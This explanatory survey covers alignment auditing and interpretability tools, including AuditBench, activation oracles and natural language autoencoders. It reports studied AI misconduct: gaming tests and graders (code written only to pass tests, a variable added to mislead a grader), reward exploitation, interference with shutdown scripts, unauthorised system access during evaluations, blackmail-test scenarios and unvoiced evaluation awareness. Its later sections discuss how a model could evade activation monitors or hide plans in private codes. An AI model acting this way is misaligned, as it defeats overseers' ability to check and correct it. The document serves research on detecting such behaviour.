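Black-box tools have the same difficulty with narrow behaviours. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five such techniques never detected a model's planted loyalty when auditors didn't know whom the model served, even if they knew the condition that activated the loyalty. Telling them whom the model served raised detection only modestly.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

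Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output for evidence of the planted behaviour, without having an agent use the tool. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tools they are given, or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. The assisted versions helped partly because they made these choices for the agent.

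A tool can also distract the agent from better uses of its time. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. They found some behaviours that agents with chat alone missed, but missed others that those agents usually caught. Steering towards honesty did more damage because it made models report faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

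The hardest step is getting from the evidence to the right hypothesis. For the model that wrote code only to pass tests, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The connection would be obvious to someone who knew the secret, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was writing the expected answers into its code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents reported it as sycophantic.

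A more capable agent might avoid many of these mistakes. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its results may matter less as agents improve. The white-box scores therefore partly reflect Haiku's ability, and they don't show that the activations lacked the information. But a developer deciding whether to rely on an audit needs to know how well the tool and its user perform together.

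### What a perfect score would show

Suppose a future auditor found the planted behaviour in all 56 models. A perfect score on n independent flaws supports, with about 95% confidence, a miss rate of no more than

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 56, this gives 5.2%. An auditor with a miss rate above this would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 56.

The 56 models are not independent, because each behaviour appears in four of them. An auditor that recognises flattery in one will probably recognise it in the other three. If the four versions of each behaviour count as one case, then n = 14 and the bound rises to 19%. The true bound lies between this and the bound for n = 56, depending on how much the versions differ. Repeating the audit 16 times on each model shows how consistent the auditor is, but does not add new flaws. Treating all 896 runs as independent would give a bound of 0.3%,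 which is far too low.

To get the bound down to 1%, an auditor would need a perfect score on 299 independent flaws. The best tool in AuditBench was tested on 14 and failed in 42% of runs, even with ten guesses in each. Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so even a perfect score would not measure false alarms. AISI's blue team lost most of its points to false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that each model really has its planted flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. These models were based on Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the Llama used for the main results. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven passed. A new auditing method based on further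 training worked on all seven, but by the same formula, seven successes out of seven support an upper bound on the failure rate no tighter than 35%.

Planting a flaw can change a model in other ways too. In the first version of AuditBench, an error in the data for the stronger concealment training taught some models to write the user's reply after their own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An auditor might realise from such a side effect that someone had tampered with the model, a clue that would be missing if the flaw had arisen in ordinary training.

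Side effects of training can make auditing harder as well as easier. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared models that had been trained in different ways to have the same planted behaviours. Some had become worse at ordinary conversation or had lost general knowledge. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, the logit lens tended to recover the quirk better when the model had kept more of its original abilities. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the damage caused the difference. But a white-box tool that fails on a damaged model might do better on an undamaged one, while the Taboo models showed that narrow training can make the same kind of tool look too good. An auditor can't correct for these errors without knowing which one applies.

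A flaw from ordinary training might also be spread more widely through the network than one researchers added in a short extra round of training, which Sheshadri and colleagues expect could make it harder to find. The 5% and 19% bounds hold only for flaws that resemble the planted ones, and adding more planted flaws of the same kind would not show whether real flaws resemble them.

AuditBench's models also differ from the adversarial models that worry auditors because they learned to avoid confessing but did not learn to plan around an investigation. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) reported that models prompted to mislead auditors defeated both black-box and white-box tests. A perfect score on AuditBench would establish no upper limit on how often an auditor misses such models.

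## Translating activations into text, 2025 and 2026

A sparse autoencoder gives auditors labelled features, but the agents in AuditBench often struggled to work out what those features implied about the model. Two newer kinds of tool do part of this interpretation by turning activations into sentences. An *activation oracle*, which some of those agents also had, answers questions about an activation. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question.

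### Asking questions about an activation

Adam Karvonen and others introduced activation oracles under that name in December 2025. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Researchers record an activation h from the original model, then give the oracle a prompt containing a question and a placeholder token. As Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the placeholder's own list of numbers r becomes, after the oracle's second layer,

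r′ = r + |r| · h/|h|

where |r| is the length of r. This adds the direction of h at the same strength as the numbers already there. The oracle then writes an answer as any language model would.

Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might tell a model to bring up quantum mechanics in its next response, record activations from that conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model will do. The original ELK reporter also learned from questions people could answer, so both designs leave doubt about whether the answers will be accurate when people can't answer the questions themselves.

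In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. They use activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the network. They ask with the two options in each order and average the results, because an oracle may favour the second option.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles at Anthropic for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When the researchers asked why a model had given a certain answer about getting past electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

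Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, raise another problem, text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had reached the same conclusion. Their improved training made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

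### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs in May 2026 to avoid the need for known answers. An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* V receives an activation h and writes a short text z. The *reconstructor* R reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

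L = average of |h − R(z)|²

over many activations, all scaled to length 1. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4 and the NLA's error is 0.12, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.4 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would give 1.

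A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, because it has never been given one before. The researchers therefore used a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at each final token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

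The rest of the training used reinforcement learning. The verbaliser described new activations, the reconstructor rebuilt each activation from its description, and training made descriptions that led to small reconstruction errors more likely. If two descriptions of the same activation gave errors of 0.1 and 0.2, for instance, the verbaliser learned to write more like the first. The reconstructor meanwhile learned from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting from the warm-start style kept the text readable. Some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text even as their FVE rose.

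By the end, the NLAs for three Claude models had an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Their explanations also improved on tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

### Russian replies and a misleading variable

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such conversations they examined, each with a different reply language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

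The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples, which are enough to establish the problem without trusting the NLA.

A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview had no such confirmation. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added the variable "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's explanations described the model as thinking about a presumed grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. The model wrote none of this in its output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions similar evidence from training Claude Opus 4.8, which appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

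Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of reading in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

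The edit shows that the text corresponds to something that affects the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the edit does not show what this is. It could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular answer, and the same edit could change any of them. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

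### Evaluation awareness that a model does not mention

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is having an affair and plans to shut it down. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him without voicing any suspicion, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model judge the explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Two researchers checked the judge against 186 explanations they had graded by hand and found 97% agreement.

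By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. Opus 4.6 never voiced suspicion in 7 of those 10. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the measure flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

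Nobody can observe directly whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect such a belief and checked whether the measure changed too. One check was the comparison between evaluations and real use. For another, they steered the model with a vector made by contrasting prompts that mentioned testing with prompts that did not. Steering towards awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

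All three checks came out as the researchers expected, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the results would have been the same if the activations recorded only that a prompt looked artificial. A model can notice that a question is formatted like a benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it. The checks show that the NLA tracks a difference between tests and ordinary use, which is useful, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

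The percentages are also hard to interpret because one flagged explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the judge wrongly and independently flagged 0.1% of explanations, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. At an error rate of 1%, it would flag 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

The NLA can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it. This was the only one of the 16 evaluations where Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion often enough for a comparison, so a low NLA reading on the others is weak evidence that the model was unaware.

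### Finding a hidden motive without the training data

The same researchers gave auditing agents a version of the reward-exploiting model from Anthropic's March 2025 game. To win, an agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. With an NLA but no access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time. Without NLAs they won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

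In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's explanations of that response. Some explanations described the habit as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any configuration. They produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it. The researchers had trained both tools only on general text, not on the documents about the fictional Oxford study.

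This removes a weakness of earlier results on this game, where agents depended heavily on searching data that described the flaw. The success rate of 12% to 15% is still low. In ten independent runs, at least one would succeed about 72% to 80% of the time, but the auditors would then have to recognise which report was right.

The verbaliser also had an advantage here, because it started as a copy of the planted model and so had already learned the documents' contents. It could in principle have drawn on that memory as well as on the activation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs without this advantage by applying verbalisers trained on four ordinary models to Taboo copies of those models. On prompts that contained none of the secret words, the explanations gave the right word at 12% to 25% of positions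 and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text was the same for each copy of a model and the verbaliser had never learned the secret word, so the information must have come from the activations.

### False details, layers and cost

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For example, a verbaliser given a text about Korean history named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Explanations are more often right about the general theme than about names or quotations, and statements that recur at several nearby tokens are more often right than those that appear once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by another method. They measured these patterns on claims about the text, which can be checked by reading it. Nobody knows whether the patterns also hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

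Each NLA translates activations from one layer. For the reward-exploiting model, the output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but never the reason for them. An auditor who didn't already know the motive might have chosen the later layer, as the researchers did for their other Claude NLAs.

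Explaining the activation at every token takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser for a Claude model writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would require about 5 million. To find a way to read fewer positions, Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations and checked which positions produced ones relevant to the threat they were studying. Choosing positions with a simple rule based on the structure of the chat usually worked better than using measurements of the model's computation. On three of four datasets, reading the best 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate from reading all of them. Training also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

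Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The model might be unable to describe its trigger even though other tools could detect it. They did not run into this problem in their audits, but if a tool could not express something, its output would not show that anything was missing.

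### A reporter that needs no human answers

In ELK terms, the verbaliser is a reporter, but reinforcement learning doesn't train it to imitate human answers. Suppose the predictor's activations reflect both a faked picture of the diamond and the theft behind it. A reporter trained on human answers isn't rewarded for mentioning the theft, but a verbaliser is, because the reconstructor can get closer to the activation if the text mentions both.

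The warm start weakens this advantage. Claude wrote the summaries for it by reading a text and guessing what another model would be thinking, so the verbaliser starts out imitating an outside observer. Reinforcement learning corrects those guesses only where doing so improves the reconstruction.

The owner of the vault also cannot choose what an NLA's explanation covers, so the explanation may never mention whether the diamond is there. The owner could ask an activation oracle directly, but only after the oracle has been trained on questions with known answers.

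### Text that identifies an activation

The deeper objection is that text can score well on reconstruction by picking out the right activation, even if it describes that activation falsely. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation made of two claims. The first is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, the second adds nothing to the score. Replacing the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

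Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee truthful text. Suppose a verbaliser writes "rock" wherever it would have written "diamond", and the other way round, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before it reads. With σ for the swap, the new pair does exactly what the old pair did:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The swap leaves every reconstruction, and so every score based on reconstruction, unchanged, but a person reading the text now believes the opposite about the diamond. The proof does not show that training produces such swaps. Denamganaï cites an experiment closer to practice, in which Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on implausible explanations. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA.

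Researchers can test how much each claim in an explanation matters to the reconstruction by deleting or changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, which is some evidence that true claims raise the score more. But removing false claims related to the text also hurt more than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if claims can raise the score by being close to the truth. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction clearly worse. This is a lower bound, since a related control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test was equally insensitive, the true share would be nearer 7%.

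A reader might still learn enough from imperfect explanations to tell a true account from a false one. Denamganaï tested this with line-ups, each containing a true account of a conversation and false ones. A model wrote the true account, such as that the user was asking about trademarks, and then changed a detail or two to make the false ones, perhaps by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another model tried to rank the true account above the false ones. Its *gain* is the increase over its score with irrelevant evidence, divided by the gap between that score and a perfect score of 1. If it scored 0.60 with irrelevant evidence and 0.65 with the NLA's explanation, the gain would be 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5%.

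| Evidence the judging model read | Gain against false rivals |
|---|---|
| The transcript | 92% to 100% |
| NLA explanations, Gemma 3 12B | About 25% |
| An activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| NLA explanations, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| The logit lens | 7% at most |

It was much easier to tell which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The explanations were therefore useful for identifying conversations but described them poorly. These were small models, and an auditor would normally have the transcript anyway. But there is less reason to trust explanations about things nobody can check if they can't be used to settle details that are in the transcript.

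### What caused an answer

An auditor needs an NLA mainly for facts that are not in the transcript, such as why a model did something. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. The activation contained this information, since a linear probe could detect from it whether the hint had affected the answer. But the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of this information.

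Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that scores stopped improving early in training. One explanation they suggest is that activations carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe results are evidence against this explanation, at least for the two models in that study.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of a wider range of behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a function called randomNum(max, min) and wrongly answered that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names evidently caused the error.

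The researchers collected thousands of such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could read the transcript and, in some runs, also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the models studied. The tools' output usually included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but the NLA's output included a claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. When a tool's output changed a prediction, it improved the prediction about as often as it worsened it.

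Opus could already infer much from the transcript in these cases, so the tools could add less than they could if a motive were deliberately concealed. But nobody had planted the behaviours, so the result is worth weighing against the success on the reward-exploiting model.

### The old worry about a private code

NLAs closely resemble the prize-winning 2022 proposals for a reporter that is useful to another AI. Those proposals could fail if the reporter's answers contained a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the verbaliser's explanations had carried hidden information in their wording or word order, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. They caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops did not grow during training.

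These tests would not detect every code ARC had in mind. In ARC's example, a claim about the far side of the moon stands for an unrelated fact, and it would still stand for that fact if it were translated into French.

Dingeto found codes of roughly this kind in a small artificial setting, where templates generated the text and every true fact was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser made false statements that the reconstructor used. One of them concerned a detail the model had not yet read. Dingeto exposed these codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbaliser. The share of claims about the coded details that affected the reconstruction then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

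Denamganaï made a similar swap with two released NLAs, using each one's reconstructor to read the other's explanations. Qwen's explanations worked at least as well with Gemma's reconstructor as with Qwen's own. Gemma's explanations worked less well with Qwen's reconstructor on the original wording of the accounts, which suggests that Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor shared some private conventions. But both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from false ones, so private codes do not explain most of the failure. Replacing the reconstructor is a stronger test than paraphrasing, though it could miss a code that two reconstructors learned independently.

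### Rewarding true statements

Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the explanations themselves. They gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the explanations and reward true claims. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. Earlier, when they used a similar reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, and a vague statement is less likely to be false.

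The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so it neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state. This supervision resembles training an ELK reporter on easy cases, and the researchers have to hope that accuracy about the text carries over to the model's thinking.

Their experiments also showed that explanations can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. Results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of ordinary training. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when an author had written a passage. A developer who trained only for the best FVE could end up with a worse auditing tool.

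The most encouraging result for ELK concerned facts that Qwen3-8B seemed to encode but could not report, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. But the much stronger Opus 4.8 did well from the text alone. The test shows that an NLA can bring out knowledge a weak model fails to express when another source can supply the answer.

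Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the tool. While the model trains, small linear classifiers learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count towards its training loss, so the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial setting, new verbalisers then reported the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, only 44% to 46% of the words that verbalisers stated were right, compared with about 6% without the extra training. A separate probe was more reliable than the text, ranking true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.82.

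Developers have to choose the facts in advance and know the correct answers during training, so the method does not help with a fact nobody has thought of. Its advantage also disappeared for words outside the chosen set. The method can't be added to a finished model, so it is unsuitable for most outside auditors.

### A target that does not cooperate

None of these experiments used a model that was trying to defeat the NLA. The reward-exploiting model and the Taboo models had learned to keep secrets in their answers, but they had not been trained to hide anything from a tool that reads activations. Dingeto did test an adversary, but it could only rewrite the explanation afterwards, not change the activations.

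The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, so if that model wanted to conceal its aims, the verbaliser might too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbaliser may be honest even when the original model would not be, because training rewards it for describing the whole activation. But the reward for mentioning a fact is only as large as the fact's contribution to the activation. If a hidden plan accounted for 0.1% of the variance, omitting it would lower the FVE from 0.700 to 0.699, and training might do little to correct such a small drop.

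Auditors could use a verbaliser trained on an earlier version of the model, from before it acquired the aims they are worried about. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that NLAs usually still work on lightly fine-tuned copies of a model, and that performance dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried. They also subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's and had the verbaliser describe the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. On models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, describing the difference worked better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models. Using an earlier version would not help if that version already had the hidden aim.

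A model that could control its own thinking might also avoid thinking about its plan at the tokens auditors read. If it thought about the plan at only 5 of the 10,000 tokens in a transcript, an auditor who read 50 random tokens would have about a 2.5% chance of reading one of those 5. Torrielli and colleagues' rule for choosing which tokens to read works much better than chance because relevant explanations tend to appear in predictable places, but an adversarial model that knew the rule would have reason to think about its plan somewhere else.

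## What partial interpretability adds to a safety decision, 2025 and 2026

No interpretability tool can yet show that a capable adversarial model is safe. Developers still have to decide whether to release their models, and even an unreliable tool may improve those decisions. In 2025, two prominent figures described different expectations for how much interpretability could contribute.

### A brain scan or a layer of defence

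In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. He hoped a scan would have a high chance of finding many kinds of problem in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would then treat the problem and scan again. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic an earlier goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

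Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability tools were ready.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2025 that he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models in time. His view of the field had moved from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

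Nanda also argued that year that current research would not produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, through either interpretability or black-box methods. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The tools miss things, and researchers have no true account of a model to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the cleaner part of the network, but he couldn't be sure. He recommended combining several imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses, so that one may catch what another misses.

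Amodei and Nanda could both be right, because Amodei's goal for 2027 concerns most problems in the models of that time, while Nanda's doubt concerns near-certainty about much more capable models. They differ more over Amodei's longer-term bet, which covers "even very advanced AI". Nanda hedged there too, because he felt unable to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

Amodei's deadline has not passed, but the published results on finding hidden flaws are still far from his goal. With natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's auditing agents found the reward-exploiting model's motive in at most 15% of runs. Even so, Anthropic now routinely uses interpretability tools in its audits, which it did not do when Amodei wrote.

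### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activation into a list of readable concepts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported on whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting users with harmful intent. The team expected that a probe using only a few autoencoder features would learn fewer accidental patterns than an ordinary probe, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

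They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. Other test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probes on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it was applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

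The autoencoders did help the team debug its data by showing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before comparing the probes, and the correction may have helped the ordinary probes. Even so, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar result from separate experiments, in which probes on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions.

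Google DeepMind's team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 it announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal on future ones, then trying the simplest method first. The team thought it would have learned more in 2024 by measuring whether autoencoders were useful than by measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations.

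*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not do better than this simple vector, which Nanda used as an argument for pragmatic interpretability.

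The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because the steering only partly suppressed its awareness and may have caused some of the misbehaviour itself. DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check would be to steer the model equally hard in unrelated directions and see whether it misbehaves as often.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also want to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, objects that this rewards interpretability methods for outperforming black-box methods rather than for producing understanding. Interpretability takes more resources than black-box methods, so research that might have led to understanding could lose the comparison and stop. This worry is reasonable for research meant for future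 models, but a developer deciding whether to release a model next week has good reason to use whichever method finds the most problems now.

### Whether other methods do the job better

The comparison with simpler methods was already central to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's well-known critique of the field, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it, especially detecting deception. He expected that if DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a GPT model, it would have used ordinary prompting.

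Segerie also rejected the idea of making a model safe by listing its features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that resembles a gun might belong to a dangerous system or just to one that can recognise guns. The abilities that make a model dangerous, such as hacking, belong to the whole system.

Several later results support him. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools helped the auditing agent far more than the white-box tools did. Black-box methods were also enough in 2025, when DeepMind investigated models that interfered with a script meant to shut them down while they worked on maths problems. Nanda told Wiblin that a colleague read the models' written reasoning and found that it treated a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task. When the team told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference fell to zero. Nanda called this outcome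 "slightly embarrassing" for the more elaborate techniques.

Anthropic also found real misbehaviour by searching records of its models' actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations' instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth after discovering transcripts that this search had missed, then extended the search to about 481 million. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no further case as serious.

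In all these cases the evidence was in the text. Segerie's claim is weaker when the text is misleading or incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on behavioural tests, and only a change to its activations showed that the score might be wrong. Agents without access to the training data also found the reward-exploiting model's motive much more often with a natural language autoencoder than with other tools.

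Segerie might not accept Sonnet 4.5 as a counterexample, because he doubted that steering counted as interpretability. Google DeepMind agrees that the project was not mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, since its value came from an application and not from understanding the model. For an auditor, the label matters less than the fact that the method needed access to the activations.

Written reasoning was also one of the strongest alternatives to interpretability, and it is becoming less informative as models learn to do more without writing. Replying to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post, Richard Ngo objected more generally that scientific breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. His point supports funding the research, but not trusting today's tools. So far, Segerie's rule fits most direct comparisons between methods, and the main exceptions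 involve things a model does not write down.

### Uses that can tolerate mistakes

An auditor can use a tool that is often wrong if later tests will expose its errors. Suppose a tool suggests 20 flaws in a model, and testing each one takes an hour. If 19 suggestions are wrong and one leads to a prompt on which the model sabotages its user's code, the auditor has spent 19 hours on false leads and found a serious problem. These tests matter because interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

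Wrong suggestions still waste time, so an auditor with only ten hours might never reach the right one. Some agents in AuditBench did worse with an extra tool because it distracted them.

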